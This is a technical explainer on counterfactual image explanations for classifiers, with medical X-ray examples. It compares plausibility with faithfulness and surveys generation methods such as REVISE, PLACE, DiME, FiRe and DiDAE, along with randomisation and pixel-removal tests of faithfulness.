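On the digits, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is only 2% lower than REVISE's, while its implausibility is 40% higher. With LeNet-5, a network designed for images, the two methods tie on unfaithfulness at 0.248. The gaps are sometimes much wider on artificial data. For one simple network that separates two clusters of points, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is 0.17, against 0.46 for Wachter and 0.53 for REVISE. But on points arranged in circles, with a joint energy model, REVISE scores 0.32 and ECCCo 0.69, although only about half of either method's counterfactuals changed the label. The measure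 also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises energy and the measure compares its counterfactuals with low-energy samples.

When Altmeyer and colleagues replaced the ordinary networks with joint energy models, which are supposed to learn more realistic patterns, the implausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals on the housing data fell from 1.94 to 0.69. The implausibility of REVISE's counterfactuals barely changed, going from 0.58 to 0.59. An engineer who looked only at how realistic REVISE's counterfactuals were could not have told which kind of model she had.

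### An opacity and a mark

A classifier with only two inputs shows how a realistic edit can hide the reason for a decision. Suppose that it looks for an opacity, the white patch that pneumonia can cause on a chest X-ray, and for a mark that one hospital puts on its films. Each input runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the score is

$$z = \text{opacity} + 4 \times \text{mark} - 2.5$$

A positive score means "pneumonia". In the training archive, the mark appeared on every film with an opacity and on no others, perhaps because the marked films all came from a ward for pneumonia patients.

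A new film has opacity 1 and mark 1, so *z* = 1 + 4 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the classifier predicts "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.92. Removing only the opacity lowers the score to 1.5, and the prediction is still "pneumonia". Removing only the mark lowers the score to −1.5 and changes the prediction to "normal", although the lung looks the same, so the classifier is using the mark as a shortcut.

The nearest flip also reveals this. The shortest route to the decision boundary changes each input in proportion to its weight:

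$$\frac{2.5}{1^2 + 4^2} \times (1,\ 4) \approx (0.15,\ 0.59)$$

Lowering the opacity by 0.15 and the mark by 0.59 brings the score to zero, and any further change in that direction flips the label. The mark accounts for 94% of the drop in the score.

Now suppose a generator makes the edit. The opacity and the mark always appear together in its training data, so it can only fade them together. The score reaches zero when both are at 0.5, because 0.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 0. The mark still accounts for four-fifths of the drop, but the picture doesn't show that. A radiologist sees a partly cleared lung and a slightly faded mark, and she credits the opacity because she knows what pneumonia looks like. Her conclusion is wrong, even though the classifier does change its answer at the point the picture shows.

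The two distributions differ sharply in this example. None of the normal films in the archive has either feature. If −*z* serves as the logit for "normal", the learned distribution gives each film a probability proportional to *e* to the power of −*z*. About 38% of its "normal" films keep more than half of the opacity, but only 12% keep more than half of the mark. Somebody who looked at a few dozen samples would notice that the opacity affects the classifier much less than the mark does.

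One sample would not be enough, because the film with neither feature is both the most probable "normal" film under the learned distribution and typical of real normal films. It therefore meets both of Altmeyer and colleagues' definitions, but the radiologist would still attribute the model's decision to the opacity. Their definition of faithfulness requires only that an image fit what the model has learned, not that it show which change mattered.

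### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that developers should never select or train explanation methods for plausibility. To show that the practice is common, they cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. A typical test compares a heat map with a region that a person outlined, such as a tumour, and gives a high score if the two overlap closely.

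That score can be low because the explanation method is poor or because the classifier relied on something other than the tumour. Choosing the method with the best overlap for a fixed classifier makes the explanations more plausible, including those for wrong decisions, without improving the classifier. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a misleading explanation. Across 16 methods applied to a brain-tumour classifier, they found that the methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly a mathematical consequence of their earlier finding that plausibility did not differ statistically between right and wrong predictions. If there is no such difference, raising plausibility overall also raises it for the errors.

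They also show that plausibility of this kind can't make a doctor and a classifier better together than the better of the two alone. Suppose that the doctor either accepts the classifier's answer or uses her own, and that her chance of accepting, *a*, has nothing to do with whether the classifier is right. The team's accuracy is then an average of the two:

$$A_{\text{team}} = a\,A_{\text{AI}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{doctor}}$$

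If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time and she accepts 70% of its answers, the team is right 87% of the time. If she instead accepts 95% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and their errors are independent, the team is right about 95% of the time. An explanation helps her tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to look worse when the classifier is wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real doctors don't simply accept or reject an answer, but the point doesn't depend on that simplification.

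Jin and colleagues' evidence that plausibility affects acceptance comes from 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded 25 brain tumours from scans, first alone and then with a classifier's answer and heat map. The neurosurgeons rated the heat maps' plausibility at an average of 6.45 out of 10 when their final decision matched the classifier's, and 3.82 when it did not. A surgeon who already agreed with the classifier would probably have liked its heat map more anyway. The researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was, but that does not remove the effect of a surgeon's first opinion.

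Their argument from a causal diagram is weaker. The diagram shows that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is fixed, which follows from how researchers calculate the two scores, since only the plausibility score involves human opinion. Over many explanations, the plausible ones could still be faithful more often, and researchers have to measure whether they are for the classifier in question.

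Jin and colleagues' definition of a misleading explanation also doesn't cover every failure. In the opacity example, the patient does have pneumonia, so the classifier is right and the explanation isn't misleading by that definition. But the classifier could be wrong later, when the hospital uses it on patients whose films lack the mark.

The most direct objection to plausibility is that a faithful explanation of a faulty classifier should look wrong. In the example above, the best edit for exposing the shortcut is a film with an obvious opacity, no mark and the label "normal". It doesn't look like a healthy lung, so a method that rewards plausibility will discard it. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, likewise don't require a counterfactual to be clinically plausible, because an auditor needs to find small changes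 that have nothing to do with disease but flip the answer. They also object that a generator explains one black box with another, and *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an external encoder (the part of a generator that compresses images) may add a bias of its own.

### What plausibility is good for

A faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. The image that the Wachter method gets the network to classify as a 7 still looks like the original 9, so comparing the two shows that the network is fragile but not what the network treats as a 7. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) says that a counterfactual must be plausible to be practically useful, and rejects adversarial examples because they exploit weaknesses in the model without changing anything a person would recognise.

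This is a good argument for edits that people can see and name, but being easy to understand is different from being plausible. Jin and colleagues describe a classifier that tells bees from flies, where the heat map highlights a flower and a caption names the flower as the important feature. That explanation is easy to understand, even though a flower is a poor reason for identifying a bee. The film with the opacity and no mark is just as easy to read. Bender and colleagues treat understandability and fidelity as separate requirements, so they avoid having to trade one for the other from the start. By fidelity they mean attention to the features that change the model's score most.

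A second argument for plausibility is that implausible edits may be noise. An optimiser that can change the pixels freely can nearly always find a faint pattern that flips the label. The pattern wasn't in the original image, so it may have little to do with why the network gave its original answer. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) therefore makes realism part of its definition of a faithful counterfactual. The edited picture must be a realistic image, realistic images close to it must also receive the new class, and the change must follow the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive. The paper can't check these conditions directly, so it measures how many of the flips also work on a retrained model.

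The worry about noise is justified, and looking odd does not make an edit more faithful. But the remedy can discard real findings. An aircraft or a hospital runs one particular network, and if a quirk of its weights caused an accident, the investigator needs to know, even if a retrained network would behave differently. A shortcut will often pass the check, though, because a second network trained on the same archive is likely to learn to rely on the same mark.

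The realism condition also depends on what counts as realistic. A radiologist would find nothing strange about a film with an opacity and no mark, since most hospitals' pneumonia films look like that. A generator trained on the archive would treat the same film as unrealistic, because the archive contains none like it. Under Altmeyer and colleagues' definition, the film is implausible for a different reason, which is that it isn't a typical normal film. It is reasonable to require an edit to resemble a real X-ray, but requiring it to resemble a real X-ray *of the target class* removes the evidence that the classifier has confused the classes.

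### When the two standards agree

The last argument for plausibility is that it does not conflict with faithfulness when the model is good. Altmeyer and colleagues say that if the learned distribution is close to the true one, a faithful counterfactual should also be plausible. A developer might then argue that a realistic picture from a generator is good enough, because her classifier is accurate and the two standards therefore agree.

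Comparing the faulty classifier with a sound one, which ignores the mark and scores films as *z* = 5 × opacity − 2.5, shows what is wrong with this.

| Film | Score, faulty classifier | Score, sound classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and mark both present | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both faded to half | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only the opacity removed | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Only the mark removed | −1.5 | 2.5 |

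The generator fades both features together, so it produces the same picture for both classifiers, and they change their answers at the same point. The radiologist's interpretation that the opacity matters is right for one classifier and wrong for the other, and she cannot tell from the picture which one she has.

Accuracy doesn't help the developer either. In every film from the archive the opacity and the mark have the same value, *t*, so both classifiers give the film a score of 5*t* − 2.5. They will make the same decisions on any test set from that archive, and so will every other classifier whose two weights add up to 5. The two classifiers differ only on the films in the last two rows of the table, which the generator can't make. Her argument therefore works only if she already knows that her classifier relies on the opacity, which is what the audit was supposed to find out.

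Even the sound classifier doesn't satisfy the condition. It ignores the mark, so its learned distribution includes normal films with the mark at every strength, although the archive contains no such films. A classifier only has to separate the classes, not learn what a whole film looks like, so an ordinary one will also ignore the position of the ribs. Samples from it may look absurd even though it makes its decisions for the right reason. An implausible sample is a reason to investigate a classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut.

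The convergence argument becomes useful if an engineer reverses the order, first making counterfactuals that depend on the classifier alone and then checking whether they are plausible. If they are, she has learned something about the classifier, as with the fall in ECCCo's implausibility on the housing data. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) follow this order when they define a model as explainable to the extent that its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible and respect practical limits, such as a person's inability to become younger. They warn that one can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

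They also try to bring the two standards together by changing the model. During training, their method generates counterfactuals, compares them with real examples of the target class and adjusts the weights to make them more similar. On artificial points arranged in circles, this reduced implausibility by 59% on one measure and 94% on another. On MNIST, the only image data they tested, the first measure improved by about 6%. The second worsened by 70%, but the standard error was more than 200 percentage points, so that result supports no conclusion. The digits in their sample pictures did become easier to recognise. Chest X-rays are far larger and more complicated than handwritten digits, so a hospital has little reason yet to expect this kind of training to make realistic counterfactuals a reliable guide to its classifier.

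## How a counterfactual image is made

Software makes a counterfactual image by repeatedly editing a copy of the original picture and running the classifier on it until the label changes. Whoever sets up this search must choose the target class, how to measure the size of an edit, which parts of the picture may change, how to keep the result realistic, and when to stop. These choices affect what the image can reveal about the classifier, and a doctor who sees only the edited X-ray can't tell what they were.

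### The search objective

The Wachter method looks for the nearest image with the target label. A computer can't search efficiently for it in that form, because the label alone doesn't show whether an edit has brought the image any closer to flipping. Engineers therefore replace the strict condition with a penalty. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* gives the quantity that the search minimises, which in the notation used so far is

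$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'),\,y^{+}\big) + d(x', x)$$

Here *ℓ* is a loss, a number that shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the target class *y⁺*, and *d* is the distance from the original image *x*. The weight *λ* sets how much reaching the target matters relative to keeping the edit small. The software computes the gradient of this sum, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. If *λ* is too low, the search settles on an image that still has its old label, because any further edit would increase *d* by more than it reduced *λℓ*. The usual remedy is to raise *λ* and search again.

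A yes-or-no classifier has only one possible target class, the one it did not choose, but when there are several classes, the target should match the question. If a detector labels a woman with a bicycle "bicycle" and an investigator asks why it did not label her "pedestrian", the target should be "pedestrian". Choosing "background" would instead show what would make the detector fail to detect her.

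### Why a plain pixel search gives invisible edits

Suppose a greyscale X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), each with a brightness from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The X-ray's score is 2.5, so the classifier labels it "collapsed lung" with a probability of 0.92.

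Now the software darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.00005, but all of them together lower it by

$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 \approx 2.51$$

The score drops just below zero and the label becomes "normal". A shift of 0.005 is little more than one grey level out of 255, so the two films look identical.

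The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks, makes the same kind of edit in one step of size *η*:

$$x' = x - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y^{+})\big)$$

A deep network isn't linear, but its score often changes almost linearly over such small shifts. The size of the shift needed depends heavily on the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has only 784, so with the same weights each pixel would have to shift by 0.32, or about 81 grey levels, which anyone would notice.

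The distance measure also affects which edit is selected. Suppose erasing a chest drain changes 500 pixels by 0.5 each, and all these changes lower the score.

| Edit | Pixels changed | Sum of the changes (L1) | Euclidean distance (L2) | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole film | 50,176 | 251 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Erased drain | 500 | 250 | 11.2 | 2.5 |

The faint pattern is ten times closer to the original than the erased drain is in Euclidean distance. The two edits are practically tied on the sum of the changes, and the erased drain alters a hundredth as many pixels. A search that penalises Euclidean distance will favour the faint pattern at every value of *λ*, because it lowers the score by the same amount with a smaller penalty. If the loss is the score and the penalty is the squared Euclidean distance, a *λ* of 0.5 stops the search halfway, at a shift of 0.0025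 per pixel and a score of about 1.25. A *λ* of 1 takes it just across the boundary, and the edit is still invisible.

### Counterfactual or adversarial example?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations "formally equivalent" to adversarial examples and consider why only counterfactual explanations seem to explain anything. They attribute the difference to what the changed features mean, and conclude that researchers need ways to interpret a network's hidden layers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper limits on the distance between the counterfactuals and adversarial examples produced, and check these limits on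 several real-world datasets.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* cites Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) for the distinction that people make adversarial examples to fool a model and counterfactuals to understand it. This is reasonable, but the purpose isn't visible in the image, because the same faint pattern could come from an attacker or from an engineer whose search for a counterfactual went badly.

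For explanation, it is more useful to ask whether a person can see and name what changed in the image than whether the classifier's new answer is wrong. A doctor can name the missing drain, and an engineer can then erase drains from other films to check whether the effect recurs. Neither adding the faint pattern nor erasing the drain changes the collapsed lung, so the answer "normal" is wrong in both cases. Judging by error would therefore class the image with the erased drain, which is the best evidence of a shortcut, as an adversarial example.

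One way to get visible edits is to train the classifier to withstand faint patterns. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* notes that such robust classifiers are often much less accurate. They are also different classifiers, so they do not help an investigator who has to explain the one that was in use. The methods below restrict the edits instead and leave the classifier unchanged.

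### Swapping in parts of a real image

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed taking the new content from a real picture. To explain why the classifier did not label a film "normal", the engineer picks another film that it did. A late layer of the classifier represents each film as a grid of cells, each describing one area. The software tries replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, keeps the swap that most raises the score for "normal", and repeats until the label changes. With 7-by-7 grids, the first round tries 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps.

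This method uses no generator, so nothing in the picture is invented, and the classifier's own scores determine which areas to swap. However, the swap happens inside the network, and if the corresponding patches are pasted into the film itself, the seams show and the label may not flip. Swapping a patch that contains both the drain and the edge of the lung replaces both at once. *Looking in the mirror* reports that such methods often produce results that people find hard to interpret, frequently fail to find a counterfactual, and need a large, varied pool of images.

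### Searching a generator's codes

REVISE, the 2019 method that made the most convincing image of a 7 in Altmeyer and colleagues' comparison, searches the short codes of an autoencoder instead of the pixels. The decoder, which turns a code back into a picture, usually can't draw a precise faint pattern across 50,000 pixels, so REVISE can't produce most adversarial examples. But in the tests in *Looking in the mirror*, its results for digits and blood cells still resembled adversarial examples, and it found no counterfactual for 21% of the blood-cell images.

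Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, add an explicit reward for realism. Their method, PLACE, uses a normalizing flow, a network made of reversible steps that can calculate how probable a code is within a given class. The search changes the code *z′* to minimise

$$\lambda_1\max\big(0.55 - p(y^{+}\mid x'),\,0\big) + \lambda_2\lVert z - z'\rVert - \lambda_3\log p_F(z'\mid y^{+}) + \lambda_4\,\text{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

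The first term falls to zero once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.55. The second keeps the new code close to the original one, and the third favours codes that are typical of the target class. The fourth penalises visible differences, as measured by a separate network (LPIPS). The classifier, decoder and flow stay fixed during the search.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, PLACE, REVISE and a third method, CLARITY, all flipped every "smiling" label. PLACE's pictures stayed closest to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.21, against 0.24 for CLARITY and 0.95 for REVISE. REVISE's pictures barely resembled the people in the originals and were the least realistic, yet they had the highest probability under the flow, so a high probability doesn't guarantee a good picture. PLACE's run took 7,526 seconds, against 4,269 for REVISE and 10,424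 for CLARITY.

The third term also reintroduces a problem from the opacity-and-mark example. It rewards images typical of the target class, so it works against an edit that removes only the mark.

### Drawing from the classifier's own features

Two methods from 2025 start from the classifier's internal features, so the choice of features doesn't depend on a separate encoder. Mirror-CFE, the method in *Looking in the mirror*, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror. It takes the image's feature vector, the list of numbers on which the classifier's last layer bases its decision, and moves it in a straight line across the boundary to its reflection. If the target class's logit starts 2 below that of the current class, the target's probability, comparing only those two classes, rises from 0.12 to 0.5 on the boundary and 0.88 at the reflection. A decoder generates an image for each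 point along the path.

The path comes entirely from the classifier, but the pictures depend on what the decoder has learned. When Mirror-CFE's developers penalised the decoder for departing from the original image, it learned to flip the label by adding invisible noise, which produced adversarial examples instead of explanations. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between pictures in proportion to distances between feature vectors. Larger pictures also came out blurred because the classifier's last layer had discarded the fine detail, so the developers had to pass information from earlier layers to the decoder to restore it.

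*Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with the filters in the classifier's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to a particular pattern. One network predicts which filters to strengthen, and by how much, to change the classifier's answer. A decoder trained to reconstruct ordinary images then turns the altered features into a picture. To support their claim of faithfulness, Khan and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching off 31 to 44 of 512 filters sharply reduced recognition of one class but lowered overall accuracy by only 2% to 3%. This is good evidence that those filters matter to the class, but it doesn't show that the decoder's pictures contain the patterns the filters respond to. The published procedure also doesn't include running the classifier on the finished picture. The examples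 are small images of digits and clothing, which are far simpler than X-rays.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a counterfactual, the software adds noise to the original until the finer details disappear, then has the model remove it in many small steps. At each step, the software uses the classifier's gradient to shift the picture towards the target class, and the diffusion model fills in details like those in its training images.

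The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, solves this by completing the remaining denoising at every step and running the classifier on the clean result. This is slow because one loop runs inside another. With 60 outer steps, the inner loop takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps in total, close to the roughly 1,800 that *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* gives for DiME. FastDiME instead estimates the clean image in a single step, which is much faster, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable.

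ACE, published by the same three researchers in 2023, begins with an adversarial attack and filters it with a diffusion model. Adding noise and removing it again erases faint patterns, so the search has to find changes that survive. A second pass then confines the edit to the areas that changed most. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* found that ACE still flipped a hair-colour classifier's labels through faint, low-contrast changes, as did DiME.

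ACE's results also show how much the distance measure matters. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same CelebA classifiers, ACE flipped 97.6% of "smile" labels and 96.2% of "age" labels with L1, but only 84.3% and 77.5% with L2.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, FiRe, avoids the long denoising sequence by working at one fixed noise level:

1. Mix the original with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40.
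2. Use the classifier's gradient to find the pixels that affect the target score most (the top 5% for smiles, 20% for pacemakers), and keep the largest connected patch of them.
3. Within this patch and those from earlier rounds, adjust the noisy picture to lower the loss.
4. Have the generator predict a clean picture in one step, and restore the original outside the current patch.
5. Stop if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85. Otherwise return to step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

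FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals of faces in 6.4 minutes. MaskDiME, which Zeng and colleagues consider the strongest recent competitor, took about three times as long. When the task was to remove a pacemaker from chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, FiRe changed the classifier's label for every image, compared with 97.7% of images for DiME. FiRe's generator first needs training for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics processors.

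Keeping only the largest patch makes the edits tidy, but it could hide a shortcut. For example, a small hospital mark in the corner of a film might strongly affect the score but be discarded because a patch over the lung is larger.

### Editing named concepts

Concept-level editing lets a person choose what to change in the image, whereas the methods so far leave that to the search. C-VCE, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, puts a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", inside a diffusion model. A user switches "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model redraws the face in a single denoising run. A mask based on gradients keeps the rest of the picture close to the original. C-VCE flipped 97.9% of "smile" labels, compared with 99.8% for an earlier method, L-DVCE, but its average pixel change was 31% smaller.

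The user chooses a concept, such as a smile, and the generator determines how it looks. If adding or removing the concept changes the classifier's answer, this shows only that the classifier responds to the generator's version of that concept. If the real reason for the answer isn't on the list of concepts, the user won't test it.

DiDAE, from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), uses a large pre-trained vision model to convert the image into a vector. It then searches a dictionary of directions in which that vector can move, ideally one per concept. For photographs, it used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. DiDAE moves the vector along one direction, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, and a diffusion model turns the result into an image.

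To choose the directions, DiDAE fits a linear model *P* that imitates the classifier. If **w** holds the weights of this model and **v** is the direction, the image reaches the boundary after a movement of

$$\delta^{*} = -\frac{P(z)}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}$$

If an image has a score of 2 and a direction adds 0.5 to the score per unit, the image must move −4 units along that direction to bring the score to 0. If the validation images allow a movement of only −3 units, DiDAE predicts that this direction alone won't flip the label.

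DiDAE can work from the classifier's outputs alone, without its gradients. On simple synthetic images of squares, it made 47.8 counterfactuals a second, while the gradient-based methods DiME, ACE and the more recent SCE made 0.02 to 0.03. On microscope images of tissue, it made 0.35 a second, about 17 times as many as SCE.

The linear model's predictions need checking on the actual classifier. The researchers planted a shortcut that made a classifier rely on water jets to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. The linear model predicted 444 flips along the water-jet direction. When the diffusion model drew the pictures, 109 of them flipped the real classifier's decision, and in 92 of those the intended feature had moved the right way. For another direction, automatically labelled "hertfordshire", the linear model predicted 309 flips, of which 4 were confirmed.

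Using DiDAE, its developers also found what they describe as a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. Edits along a direction labelled "tracks" changed the classifier's answer 40 times. But many of these edits redrew the whole scene, sometimes leaving an empty track, which the classifier called a freight car. The empty track is good evidence that the classifier can answer "freight car" when there is none in the image, but weaker evidence that the rails caused the answer, because the viewpoint and the rest of the scene had changed too.

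### When to stop

PLACE stops pushing towards the target at a probability of 0.55, and FiRe stops at 0.85. Stopping early keeps the edit small. When Zeng and colleagues turned off early stopping, FiRe flipped just as many labels, but its images were less realistic and changed more unrelated features of the face.

But an edit that stops too early may be invisible. For the blood cells and most of the clothing, the first pictures that Mirror-CFE produced beyond the boundary were adversarial examples. Visible differences appeared only as the features moved further towards the reflection. *Looking in the mirror* recommends showing the whole sequence, arguing that the most critical changes come first and the optional ones later. That is sensible for digits, where the first changes were visible strokes, but nobody could interpret the first change to the blood cells.

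The stopping point should also match the threshold in use. If a hospital flags every film with a probability of disease of 0.05 or more, it would clear an edited film only if the film scored above 0.95 for "normal". A search that stops at 0.85 can leave the probability of disease as high as 0.15, and the hospital would still flag that film.

### The classifier's part and the generator's

The more a method relies on a generator, the more of the finished picture comes from something other than the classifier.

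| Method | What comes from the classifier | What comes from elsewhere | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | The direction of every pixel change | Nothing | Gradients | Invisible pattern |
| Region swapping | The choice of areas | Content from a real image | Internal features | Mismatched patches, or no flip |
| REVISE, PLACE | The push towards the target class | The whole picture, from the decoder | Gradients | Changed identity, or a search that stalls near the boundary |
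| Mirror-CFE, FCVE | The altered features | Their appearance, from a decoder | Internal features | Blur, or invisible noise |
| DiME, FiRe | The push towards the target class and, in FiRe, the area to edit | All new detail, from the diffusion model | Gradients | Changes to hair or background |
| ACE | The initial attack | The filter that decides which changes survive | Gradients | Faint changes that pass the filter |
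| C-VCE | The final label | The concept and its appearance | Gradients for the mask | No edit for rare combinations |
| DiDAE | The scores that guide the choice of direction, and the final label | The dictionary and the drawing | Outputs only | A redrawn scene |

The easiest way to spot unrelated changes is to subtract the original picture from the edited one. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a version of their method that used the usual sequence of decreasing noise flipped 90% of "smile" labels. The difference images showed strong changes not only in the mouth but also in the hair and background, which someone looking only at the new smile would have missed.

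A generator can also replace the input with the kind of picture it tends to produce. How much it replaces depends largely on the noise level. In FiRe, the original image makes up 60% of the starting mixture. At a noise level of 0.8, it makes up only 20%, so the generator has to generate much more of the picture. The flip rate was 99.9% at both levels, but the pictures were far less realistic at the higher one.

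A simple control is to run the image through the generator without steering it towards the target class. If the label still flips, or the score moves most of the way to the boundary, the reconstruction is responsible rather than the edit. This can happen even when the two pictures look alike, because some ways of encoding an image for a diffusion model lose fine detail. DiDAE's default encoding reproduces the original exactly when no edit is made, which removes this source of error.

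### When the label does not flip

A search that never flips the label can reveal something about the search, the generator or the classifier, and an engineer can find out which. Papers usually count such a search as a failed explanation.

If the label doesn't flip, the search may have been too weak. A basic version of Zeng and colleagues' method flipped 41.6% of "smile" labels with one update and 95.2% with 15. In the full method, lowering the noise level from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced the flip rate from 99.9% to 87.3%, because too much of the original image remained for the generator to change it. The classifier was the same in every test, so the missing flips were due to the settings. An engineer should try more updates and more noise before drawing any conclusion about the classifier.

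If that doesn't help, the auditor should check whether the picture shows the change she asked for. The C-VCE paper reports attempts to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the "beard" label in 74.8% of cases, often by pasting on unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE flipped it in only 1.3%, because its generator mostly left the faces as they were. The paper presents this as respect for the data, but it tells an auditor little about how the classifier handles bearded women, since the classifier hardly ever received a picture of one. The result is still useful, because if the classifier was trained on the same archive, it has had little training on that combination either, and the auditor knows which real photographs to collect.

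When the realistic search fails to flip the label, a plain pixel search is a useful comparison. It nearly always flips the label, and when it does, the classifier's boundary is close to the image but the realistic search did not reach it. The cause may be the generator's limits or the search settings.

The most informative case is an edit that clearly removes the feature while the label stays the same. This shows that the classifier did not need that feature for this decision, but not that it ignored it. Suppose a classifier scores chest X-rays as

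$$z = 3 \times \text{collapse} + 3 \times \text{drain} - 2.5$$

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A film with both scores 3.5, a probability of 0.97. Erasing the drain lowers the score to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, and the label is still "collapsed lung". Re-expanding the lung has exactly the same effect. Someone who recorded only the labels would conclude that neither feature mattered, although together they account for the whole decision. The engineer should therefore record the score before and after each edit, and also try removing features in pairs.

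Sometimes the person making a counterfactual image hopes that the network's decision won't change. If the developer of the runway detector suspects that the network uses the grass beside the runway, she can replace the grass with sand in 500 frames and check whether the detector still marks the runway. If it does in every frame, and the frames are independent, she can be 95% confident that the edit would make the detector miss the runway in fewer than about 0.6% of similar frames. She also has to check that the generator replaced the grass in all 500 frames and left the threshold markings unchanged.

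## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

An engineer has no correct answer to check an explanation against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what mattered to a model wouldn't need a method to estimate it. But she can run experiments whose results should differ between faithful and unfaithful explanations. It makes sense to start with those that take little effort, which can only rule a method out, before moving to the more demanding ones, which test what a particular network used in a particular image.

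### Randomise the network

The first experiment destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new saliency map after each step. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, the map can't explain how the network relates scans to diagnoses.

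Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, a common method based on a network's last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't involve the network. They look convincing because people expect the evidence for a bird to lie along its outline.

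With integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, people could still make out the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised much of the network. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the blank image. The background of a handwritten digit is black, like the blank image, so it always gets zero and the digit stands out whatever the weights are.

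An engineer can run the same experiment on counterfactual images. If the software draws the same re-expanded lung for the real network and for one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the lung came from the image generator rather than from what the real network learned.

Later work has weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. It put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to detectors, which are closer to the runway system. A detector outputs the position of a box as well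 as a label, and an engineer should test the explanation of each separately.

A method that passes has shown only that its output depends on the weights. It could still mark the wrong pixels.

### Remove the marked pixels

If a map marks the pixels that matter, blanking them out should lower the network's accuracy. But accuracy can also fall because the network was not trained on pictures with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. More than four-fifths of the original fall therefore came from testing the network on a kind of picture it was not trained on, rather than from lost information.

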